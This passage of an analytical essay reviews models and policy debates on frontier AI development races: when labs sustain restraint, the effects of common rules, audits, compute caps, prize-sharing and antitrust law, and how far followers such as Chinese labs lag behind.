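- With three left, the minimum rises to 0.75, and the lab at 0.7 starts to race.
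- The last two would lose by pacing alone, so they race too.

Four labs with discount factors of 0.55 would all have kept up their restraint, although on average they are less patient than the four that gave it up. The outcome depends on whether each lab can tolerate the departures that come before its own, so one impatient lab can end restraint in a group that is patient on average. A lab that foresees the whole sequence has no reason to wait its turn, so the lab at 0.7 would start to race as soon as it realised that the lab at 0.45 was about to.

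### When labs only suspect indifference

Restraint can also fail when no lab is indifferent to risk but some suspect that others are. Suppose two labs face the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and one considers testing its rival by pacing for a round, then racing forever if the rival races. If the rival is indifferent, the lab loses 1 by testing, because it gets 0 for pacing alone in that round instead of 1 for racing together. If the rival is cautious and also starts by pacing, both can keep pacing indefinitely.

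With a discount factor of 0.9, the test is worthwhile unless the lab thinks there is more than a 94 percent chance that its rival is indifferent to risk. With a discount factor of 0.55, just above the minimum for restraint, the test is worthwhile only if the lab thinks that chance is below about 31 percent. Suspicion is therefore most likely to end restraint where restraint was already fragile. It is also more likely to do so if a lab cannot reverse its decision, as in *Racing to Ruin*, because the lab then can't limit the test to a single round.

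With more than two labs, the effect of suspecting that rivals are indifferent to risk depends on how the danger arises. Suppose a lab has four rivals, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being indifferent. If each lab adds separately to the danger, and three labs are enough to make joint restraint worthwhile, the lab needs at least two cautious rivals, and the chance of this is 99.6 percent. If one indifferent lab is enough to cause disaster, all four rivals must be cautious, and the chance falls to 66 percent.

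A lab's past conduct is an imperfect guide to whether it is indifferent to risk. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who made an unsafe choice in the first round were more likely to make unsafe choices later, but the association was only marginally significant in the fullest regression. A rival's early speed may therefore be weak evidence of what it will do later.

Unsafe behaviour could also come from a lab that would respond to restraint. In the evolutionary model that accompanies the experiment, when the maximum risk is 60 percent and success strongly determines which strategies spread, the most common players start with an unsafe choice and then copy their opponent. Two labs that followed this strategy would race each other forever. Each would see the other act just as an indifferent rival would, though either would have slowed down if the other had done so first.

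### Cautious and reckless teams in an evolving population

The examples above specify how many labs are indifferent. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead asked which kind of developer would become common if developers imitated whoever did best. Their model has three kinds of team. Always-safe teams take precautions in every round, and always-unsafe teams never do. Conditionally safe teams take precautions in the first round and then copy their rival's previous move. An always-unsafe team acts as an indifferent developer would, whatever its reasons.

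Two teams race over many rounds, dividing a market each round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish the race wins a large prize, which they share if they tie. A safe team pays for precautions and moves at a speed of 1, while an unsafe team skips them and moves at a higher speed, s. But a team that is unsafe throughout has a probability p of a setback that destroys everything it has earned. Teams in a population of 100 then tend to switch to strategies that earn more.

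In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income from each round. Two unsafe teams share the prize as two safe teams would, but they finish s times as fast, so they earn s(1 − p) times as much per round after allowing for setbacks. All teams are better off being safe if this is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe teams need a higher risk than this to hold their own, because an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. In a population split evenly between the two, an unsafe team earns half a prize against its own kind and a whole one against safe teams, for a total of 1.5. A safe team earns half a prize against its own kind and nothing against unsafe teams. Unsafe teams therefore earn 3s(1 − p) times as much, and safety spreads only if

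p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, these cutoffs are 33 percent and 78 percent. Between them, every team would be better off if all were safe, but the population becomes unsafe.

Conditionally safe teams do not change this result. When such a team meets an unsafe one, it falls behind in the first round and never catches up, so the unsafe team wins the prize. The threat to race in return is useless if the race ends before the retaliation has any effect.

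In the version with N teams, a conditionally safe team stays safe only if every other team was safe in the previous round. The lower cutoff stays the same, but the upper one becomes 1 − 1/(NHs), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. At a speed of 1.5, the range in which safety would be better for all but does not prevail is:

| Teams | Range of setback risk |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% to 78% |
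| 3 | 33% to 88% |
| 5 | 33% to 94% |
| 10 | 33% to 98% |

Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to include at least one team that always acts unsafely, and that team then wins the race. This supports the view that a single reckless developer can undo the caution of the rest, at least when the race is short and the winner takes nearly everything.

In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and teams have time to respond to each other. Suppose the market is worth 4 per round, precautions cost 1, and nobody discovers unsafe development. Always-safe teams then prevail over always-unsafe ones only if the risk of a setback is above 64 percent, but conditionally safe teams prevail at any risk above 25 percent. Reciprocal restraint therefore seems able to withstand reckless rivals if there is enough time.

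However, the result depends partly on a questionable assumption. When a conditionally safe team copies an unsafe rival, it becomes unsafe in nearly every round, but the payoff formula leaves out its risk of a setback. Including that risk would raise the cutoff for two teams from 25 to 50 percent, and the effect is greater in larger groups. With five teams and a market worth 6, the cutoff would rise from 17 to 83 percent. Conditional restraint would still do better in a long race than in a short one, but it is much less robust than the original figures suggest.

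Always-safe teams do better if customers may find out about unsafe work and refuse to buy the product. If the chance of this is 50 percent in each round, they prevail over always-unsafe teams at any level of setback risk, because they get the whole market whenever customers reject the rival's product. A conditionally safe team loses this advantage when it responds to a rival's unsafe work by working unsafely itself.

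Han and colleagues also conclude that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. With two teams and a market worth 4, both teams would earn more by being unsafe if the risk of a setback were below 50 percent. But this comparison counts only the teams' own earnings, so it is not a reason to tolerate dangers to everyone else.

In the main model, a setback hurts only the unsafe team, but the case for mutual restraint depends on a disaster that labs share. Han and colleagues therefore tried a version in which a setback also destroys some or all of the other team's earnings. In short races, this does not change the cutoffs, because a safe team that has lost the prize has little left to lose. In long races, it makes unsafe teams more common.

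In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fear of a common disaster makes firms slow down because they look ahead and try to avoid ruin. Teams in the evolutionary model instead copy whoever is earning more, and a disaster that hurts safe and unsafe teams equally doesn't make recklessness look any worse by comparison. If labs mostly imitate successful rivals, a shared danger will restrain them much less than if they planned ahead.

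In both versions, any team can compete with and imitate any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues instead placed always-safe and always-unsafe teams in networks. When every team had the same number of connections, the results hardly changed. When a few teams had many connections and most had few, unsafe development became less common under almost all conditions, in both short and long races. Cimpeanu and colleagues infer that influencing a few well-connected developers could sway the rest.

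The simulations had at least 100 teams, though, whereas a handful of frontier labs that all compete with one another is closer to the case in which every team is connected to every other. The finding is more relevant to the many smaller developers that follow the leading labs' example. It is less encouraging if the indifferent developer is itself one of the leaders, since the others would then be copying that developer.

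## The view that only a rule binding every developer can slow the race

A developer indifferent to risk won't slow down just because its rivals do, and cautious labs that suspect a rival is indifferent may not slow down either. A common rule limiting the pace of every developer at once would apply regardless of what each feared or expected of the others. Supporters think voluntary restraint achieves too little to replace such a rule. Opponents reply that a coordinated slowdown would shield the leading labs from competition, break antitrust law or hand the lead to China.

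### One lab's restraint and a rule for all

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a common rule that sets a single research share for all three labs, chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab adopts the common-rule share alone | 0.06%; rivals 35% | 69 months; rivals 20 | 57% |
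| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

When one lab restrains itself, its rivals cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the industry gets 27 percent of the risk reduction that the common rule would bring. If the lab makes a milder cut, to 10 percent, it achieves 30 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs.

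Rivals may respond to restraint by speeding up. In the model, they match a small slowdown only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each lab's continuing business, where N is the number of labs. That multiple is 3 for three labs, 8 for four and 15 for five. Gan sets the prize at 3 times the business, so with four or five labs, rivals would speed up if they were not already at their limit.

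A lab loses more from a month of delay when it is racing than when a common rule delays everyone equally. In the model, three racing labs accept another month only if it reduces cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, the only loss is that payoffs arrive later, so the requirement falls to 0.25 points. For the same reason, a voluntary promise to keep to the common-rule share would not last in the model, because any lab that broke it would gain far more than it lost.

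In the model, labs that cut their research share more than 800-fold, to 0.06 percent, take less than four times as long, because compute doubles every six months.

A common rule reduces risk more when racing at full speed is more dangerous. If racing carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75, the rule would lower the risk by 21 percentage points, to 3.8 percent, instead of by 69 points.

The comparison doesn't prove that *only* a common rule can work. Each lab in the model fixes its research share once for the whole period, so it cannot reward a rival for restraint or punish one for speeding up. This excludes the responses that sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and Gan acknowledges that letting strategies change over time could alter the results. The 27 percent figure measures what a lab achieves by acting alone, which is an easier alternative for a common rule to beat than several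 labs watching one another.

### Safety audits and the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes its terms, each company undertakes to put in place four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment
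- an internal team that makes sure the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members to review what the audits find

The signatories also agreed to hold regular meetings on safety standards. The Accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and places no limit on how fast anyone develops AI.

In Gan's model, audits of this kind can lower the risk without slowing the race. If audits led every lab to double its safety share from 5 to 10 percent of compute, racing labs would raise their research share from 50 to 59 percent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 67.5 percent. At a safety share of 25 percent, these labs would put all their remaining compute into research.

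Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If labs learned 25 percent more from each month of research, the risk at an unchanged pace would fall to 63 percent. But the labs would speed up, and the risk would settle at 66 percent. They would speed up because, once models are safer, another month of delay reduces the risk by less, while finishing first is worth as much as before.

Turning the four layers into law, which the Accord leaves open, would make the audits compulsory but still let each lab set its own pace. The Accord could help prepare for a limit on pace, since an evaluator with access to a lab's systems could also check how much compute goes into research. But the Accord does not currently require companies to publish audit results, so rivals would not learn from them which labs were holding back.

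### Publishing every finding at once

Gan finds one arrangement that slows labs without a rule limiting their pace. Every lab would publish its capability findings immediately. All labs would then work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and speed would no longer help a lab win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's AI, so a lab would take into account all the danger its research added instead of a third of it. As a result, the labs would choose on their own the same pace that a common rule would set.

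The result holds only if labs publish all their research immediately. A lab that published six months late would keep a six-month head start. At Gan's baseline, that raises its chance of beating two equal rivals from 33 to 44 percent. Labs that kept part of their research private would have a similar reason to hurry.

The result also depends on every lab fearing the catastrophe. The shared frontier advances with the average share of compute that the labs spend on research. If one of three labs ignored the danger and spent 95 percent of its compute on research, the average would be 32 percent even if the other two did none. By the model's formula, all three would then complete the takeoff period in about 21 months, at a risk between 66 and 75 percent. An outsider could do still more harm by using everything the labs published and publishing nothing. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of this result,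 though they would also receive the findings.

### Limits on compute and licences

The most direct rule is a cap on the compute each developer may use for research, enforced through chips and data centres. It restrains developers equally, whether they fear the danger or dismiss it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a version for the United States and China that the AI Futures Project calls Plan A. Each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters.

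With more labs, inspectors have more sites to check, and each lab is more tempted to cheat because it has more rivals to overtake. The difficulty of inspection also depends on how strict the ceiling is. By the formulas in Gan's model, a lab that was allowed to use 0.06 percent of its compute for research but secretly used 0.25 percent would finish a year early and raise its chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent. To catch it, inspectors would have to notice the misuse of about a fifth of one percent of its compute.

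The milder rule in the table, which delays arrival by no more than 12 months, would be much easier to police than the strictest one. To gain a year under the milder rule, a lab would have to raise its research share from 7.7 to 50 percent. However, even if every lab obeyed it, the risk of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

A licence would require a developer to satisfy a regulator before training or releasing a model. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, which supplies several of Gan's inputs, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In the example, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent, though the figure is a judgement. A developer indifferent to risk could no longer proceed on its own estimate of the danger, and the regulator could refuse a licence to an additional lab if that lab would push the total risk too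 high. The regulator would have to assess each model's danger, which is harder than counting chips. It would also have to count chips, because otherwise a developer could train without a licence.

### Penalties and shared prizes

Liability and prize-sharing change what a lab gains by winning but let each lab choose its own pace. Tan's model, in which the first of two players to deploy AGI takes the prize, can show how large these measures would have to be to offset the advantage of deploying first. Suppose the prize is 10, deployment costs 1 and the AI has a 20 percent chance of being misaligned. The first player's expected advantage over the other is then 0.8 × 10 − 1, or 7.

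Taking about 44 percent of the prize from the winner would remove that advantage. To do the same, a penalty for deploying misaligned AI would have to be 35, or three and a half times the prize, because the developer would pay it only one time in five. Both players suffer the disaster whichever one deploys, so these figures also apply to a developer that ignores the disaster but cares about money. But nobody could collect a penalty after human extinction, so a government would have to charge for the risk in advance, perhaps through compulsory insurance.

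Sharing the prize also has a large effect among Gan's three labs. If the winner divided half the prize equally among all three, each lab's research share would fall from 50 to 8.4 percent of compute and the risk from 75 to 49 percent. If it divided the whole prize, the risk would fall to 12 percent. A lab that ignored the danger would still race, because it would have no reason to wait for its share. Monitors would check the winner's earnings instead of its compute, and someone would have to make the winner pay even though it might be the most powerful organisation in the world.

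### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

Labs could sign a pledge that takes effect only when enough of them have joined. In the earlier five-lab game, a lab loses 1 by pacing and gives every lab, including itself, a benefit of 0.4. Five cautious labs would all sign a pledge that needed five signatures, because a lab that signed would lose nothing if another refused, and a lab that refused would forgo its own gain of 1.0.

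One indifferent developer could block that pledge forever. A pledge that needed only four signatures would still take effect if that developer refused, and would give each signatory 0.6. But if all five labs were cautious, each would want to be the one that didn't sign, because that lab would get 1.6. The pledge therefore has to require signatures from every developer except those that would really refuse, and the others can only guess how many would. Once the pledge took effect, signatories would be as tempted to cheat as under any other promise, so it would need the same inspections as a compute limit and some penalty for breaking it.

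### Fewer labs or a public one

Governments could also reduce the number of competitors. If a crowded industry puts more of its resources into speed, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found, mergers should shift some of those resources back to safety. In Gan's model, a single cautious lab would choose the pace a common rule would set, even without the rule, because it would have no rival to beat. Mergers would require less monitoring of research than a common rule, but regulators would have to prevent new labs from forming, and a merger would not restrain a developer indifferent to risk that stayed outside it.

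A cautious public developer would add a competitor instead. Suppose that a private lab would cause a catastrophe with probability 0.6 if it finished first, that a public lab would do so with probability 0.1, and that the public lab would finish first a quarter of the time. The overall probability of catastrophe would fall from 0.6 to 0.475. However, the added competition might make the private labs hurry, and if their probability of causing a catastrophe rose above about 0.77, the public lab would increase the overall risk. Its success would also depend on outside evaluators confirming that it was as careful as it claimed, and it could protect the world from a reckless rival only by finishing first.

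### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Gan calculates how likely timely detection of cheating must be for a mutual pause to hold in a game between two countries, one of them six months behind. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time and 1.0 if it does. If the probability of timely detection is p, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p, so a country complies if p is at least 32 percent.

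At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to respond before the follower overtakes it. Inspections that would take an average of 31 months to find a violation are therefore frequent enough to deter one. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, so this level of monitoring is better at deterring a rival that weighs the risks than one that ignores them.

A country indifferent to catastrophe would be much harder to hold to a pause. If it assigned zero risk to every outcome, the same formulas would give it 2.8 for a mutual pause, 2.2 for a mutual race and 4.2 for successful cheating. Deterring it from cheating would take a 70 percent chance of detection. It would refuse to sign, because a mutual pause would gain it only 0.6 over a mutual race, while its share of the monitoring would cost 2.7.

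The requirement also becomes harder to meet over time. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme can catch up faster. The 12-month response window shrinks to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. After month 18.9 in Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. A two-month delay before the other side can restart brings that date forward to month 10.9. Committing both countries to the same verified safety research delays it to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring delays it to month 31.8. If monitoring cost twice as much, neither country would agree to begin.

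The threat to restart must also be credible. If a race would carry an 80 percent risk, as it does in the takeoff scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a violation. Safety research during the pause lowers that risk, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. Gan chose the countries' payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts.

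Developers that are nearly equal need closer monitoring. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Competing labs within one country probably resemble this case more than the main example. But their government can compel inspections, so it does not have to keep the cost of monitoring below what each lab gains by cooperating.

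### The charge that pacing is a cartel

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asked AI companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits on development. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the measures could include capability checkpoints and limits on training compute and on the use of AI to improve AI. Smaller companies saw the proposal as a threat to their business.

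Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, says in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown "would lock in the advantage of the small number of labs" with the most compute, capital and distribution. Perplexity, another AI company, thinks people should be sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. An industry-wide freeze would preserve that gap just as both companies consider selling shares to the public.

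Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce American antitrust law, adds that rivals shut out of a market must either sell themselves to an incumbent or close. The leaders would then face fewer competitors even after the freeze ended.

The objection that a binding rule locks in incumbents is strong against a rule that slows every developer by the same amount, because it keeps them in their present order. It is weaker against a ceiling on capability, which would stop the leaders and let followers catch up. But letting more labs reach the frontier also gives the leaders more rivals, which strengthens the incentive to race if the ceiling is ever lifted. It is therefore hard to design a rule that neither locks in incumbents nor adds close competitors.

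Gan's common rule resembles a cartel in that it maximises the labs' joint payoff and leaves out consumers. But the labs slow down under it only to avoid catastrophe, since the model has no prices and, without that danger, their joint payoff would be highest at full speed. Real labs could want a slowdown both to survive and to charge more, and Gan does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

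### Antitrust law and the consumer lawsuit

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat a "naked" agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal without examining its effects. If a restraint accompanies a legitimate collaboration, they apply the rule of reason, which weighs benefits to competition against harms. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save a pacing agreement that a court classifies as naked. Labs that invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable are in a much better legal position.

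Several current and former officials see no need for an antitrust exemption. In Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, says that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law already permits genuine collaboration on safety. The article also cites a 2014 government statement that allowed companies to share technical information about cyber threats, but warns that the statement may not cover coordination on development speed or release dates.

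Outside specialists mostly agree with the officials. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One doubted that courts may count safety benefits as offsetting harm to competition. Another thought the best policy was to regulate frontier AI in advance, which would amount to a common rule if it limited pace.

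On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in a federal court in Northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of subscriptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs argue Amodei's essay was an offer, and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted it by publicly expressing support the same day.

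The court must decide whether public approval of an essay amounts to an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, and Altman replied that labs did not need to wait for one before starting work.

The case has so far been about procedure. On 27 October the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the joint case and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case. Three days later, Legal 500 said the judge had yet to decide the central question and noted that the White House Accord gives its signatories no immunity.

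According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs object to private coordination, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. If they win, labs will find voluntary restraint riskier, and a legal rule will become the safer route to a joint slowdown.

### The fear that China would overtake

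A rule that binds only American labs could let foreign ones catch up. President Trump wrote of the proposed slowdown that "the only one that is happy about it is China", WKAR reports. Gan's main scenario partly supports this worry. The foreign follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Under the domestic common-rule share of 0.06 percent, the leader would lose its lead after about 13.6 months.

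A weaker domestic rule can preserve the lead, but it removes less of the danger. If both countries race, the global risk is 80 percent. The best constant research share for the leader is 2.5 percent, which lowers the risk to 57 percent, and more than half of the remaining risk comes from the follower. A monthly ceiling on risk raises the global risk to 97 percent, because it slows the leader most when its AI is most dangerous and gives the follower time to catch up at that point.

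A joint pause lowers the risk much more if it lasts longer. The global risk falls to 29 percent if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and to 27 percent if both countries do. A joint pause of 24 months lowers it to 7 percent, while a leader that paused alone for that long would lose its lead. These figures assume that the first country to complete the takeoff period ends the danger from both. If the follower's AI stays dangerous afterwards, the risk with a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent.

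Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, wants a negotiated freeze with China until both governments can ensure that humans stay in control. Amodei thinks any agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that a violation would not threaten a country's military survival. His essay has also met suspicion in China, which has little reason to accept a rule designed to keep it behind. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, Chinese state media noted the essay's stated aim of widening the American lead, and *China Daily* compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

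### President Trump and Congress

President Trump also rejects the reason for slowing down. He has called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", and Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes him as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. His signature on the Accord suggests that he will accept voluntary controls on safety, but those controls do not cover pace. Supporters of a common rule can answer his argument about China by proposing a reciprocal agreement, but they have no similar answer to his disbelief in the danger. An American rule would be hard to pass or enforce without his support.

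The companies have also sought protection from antitrust law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had tried to provide it through a defence bill. By early October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. An exemption would permit labs to slow down together but not require them to, so a developer indifferent to risk could continue at full speed.

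Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), published on 5 November, describes it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo regular review by outside evaluators. Under the framework behind the bill, the rules would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research is above $1 billion. This would exempt most smaller companies, which partly answers the objection that regulation protects incumbents.

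Under the bill, the government could block a model's release or use only to prevent a foreseeable disaster in the near future that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, by asking a federal judge in Washington. Truthout objects that the labs might pay the evaluators' salaries. Even with independent evaluators, the bill as described would require careless developers to undergo safety checks but wouldn't limit how fast they train. In Gan's model, it would therefore leave the incentive to race unchanged.

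## Whether new developers can catch up with labs that slow down

Some analysts dispute the assumption, common in arguments against slowing down, that another developer will soon overtake any lab that does. They argue that newcomers lack the computing power to pass the leaders and depend on them for much of their own progress. If so, the leading labs could slow down for as long as their lead lasted, even if every developer behind them ignored the danger. Amodei writes, in a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if American companies slow down by more than their lead.

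Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese labs to a water-skier, who may at times move faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it. mtslive's *America First* concludes that measures to slow American labs would probably also slow open models elsewhere. The AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* defends a scenario in which Chinese labs steal American algorithms and even finished models but never fully close the gap, because they have too few chips.

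### A leader that pauses with a six-month lead

Suppose a leader is six months ahead, meaning its rival would need six months at its present speed to reach the leader's current capability. If the leader stops and the rival keeps up its speed, the rival catches up in six months. If the rival had been learning from the leader's new releases and slows to half speed without them, it takes twelve months.

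| Length of pause | Rival at full speed | Rival at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Leader 3 months ahead | Leader 4.5 months ahead |
| 6 months | Level | Leader 3 months ahead |
| 9 months | Rival 3 months ahead | Leader 1.5 months ahead |
| 12 months | Rival 6 months ahead | Level |

A leader that slowed to half speed instead of stopping would keep its lead for twelve months if its rival stayed at full speed, and indefinitely if the rival also slowed to half speed.

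ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. From past trends, IFP infers that this alone should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. Chinese models are only six or seven months behind, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer prompts one model and uses its answers to train another. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese labs gain somewhat more than this difference by following, since they can also buy older training data cheaply and copy methods that others have shown to work.

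If American labs stopped and copying kept helping Chinese labs as much as it does now, Chinese labs would catch up in about 6.5 months. If copying stopped helping on the first day, they would need about 13 months. The likely figure is somewhere in between, because Chinese labs could still learn from the leaders' existing models, but would learn less from them as they caught up. The 13-month case, in which Chinese labs progress at half speed, is therefore close to the most favourable one for the leader.

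A limit on compute would reduce the lead less than a full stop, since each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the previous one took. A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings. If that advantage is worth 13 months, American labs would lose a little over three months of lead by permanently giving up half their compute. Giving up three-quarters would lose them 6.5 months, enough to erase the whole observed lead unless followers also had less to copy. ChinaTalk expects such restrictions to use up a good part of the American lead but not all of it.

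### Who is near the frontier

Three companies are trading first place at the end of 2026, with a fourth close behind. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. Late that month, the newsletter thezvi quoted a user who said Google's new Gemini Neon had solved problems that Fable 5.2 could not.

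These companies have little or no lead over one another. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its data from late May, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of each other, and their margins of error overlapped. A lab that paused alone might lose its place within weeks. The leading labs share the six-month lead, so they can use it only by slowing down together.

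### How far behind the rest are

Researchers usually measure a lag by how long ago the best model was as good as the follower's is now. Epoch AI does this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and has done it for Chinese models of every kind. The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page has newer results. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer, compares each open-weight model on its release day with earlier closed ones. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes his project in Japanese.

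| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Open and closed models on cyber tasks, to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models on furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models on cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
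| HeadTopics | Open models at release, May 2024 to December 2026 | Mostly 2 to 6 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models, November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

Epoch AI's figure of four months comes from a lenient test. It counts an open model as caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5 percent of recalculations from resampled scores. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the lag is six months. Open models were also 8 points behind on average, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

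Public tests probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can train towards them. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Most of these measures also rely on release dates. American labs often hold back their strongest models for months, so ChinaTalk adds two months to its estimate of the American lead.

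AISI's result covers only cyber skills. Its simulated networks have no defenders, and AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the result may slightly underestimate them. AISI found that open models' lag had narrowed from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. But the open models it tested had caught up only with closed models released up to February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen, and AISI does not predict whether open models will make the same jumps.

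Raschka's figures are low partly because a follower is closest to the frontier on the day it releases a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out. By 3 December it was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. He also uses an early version of the Artificial Analysis index so that old and new models face the same tests. The current version includes newer tests, such as one for made-up answers, on which Chinese models do worse. This may explain much of the gap between his figure of three months and the nine months in Tom's Hardware.

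Percentages are even less reliable, because they depend on where an index puts its zero and don't measure how long it would take to catch up. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had shrunk to about 3 percent, the lowest on record. By the scores above, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 28 percent below the leader on the current Artificial Analysis index but 8 percent below on the early version, where it has 337 points to the leader's 368.

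All these measures describe the past, but a lab considering slowing down needs a forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the frontier was at the follower's level from how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The second figure is a forecast and depends on chips, talent and much else. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would become if American labs slowed down. No published lag measures this, because the leaders were still advancing when analysts measured it.

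### What holds newcomers back

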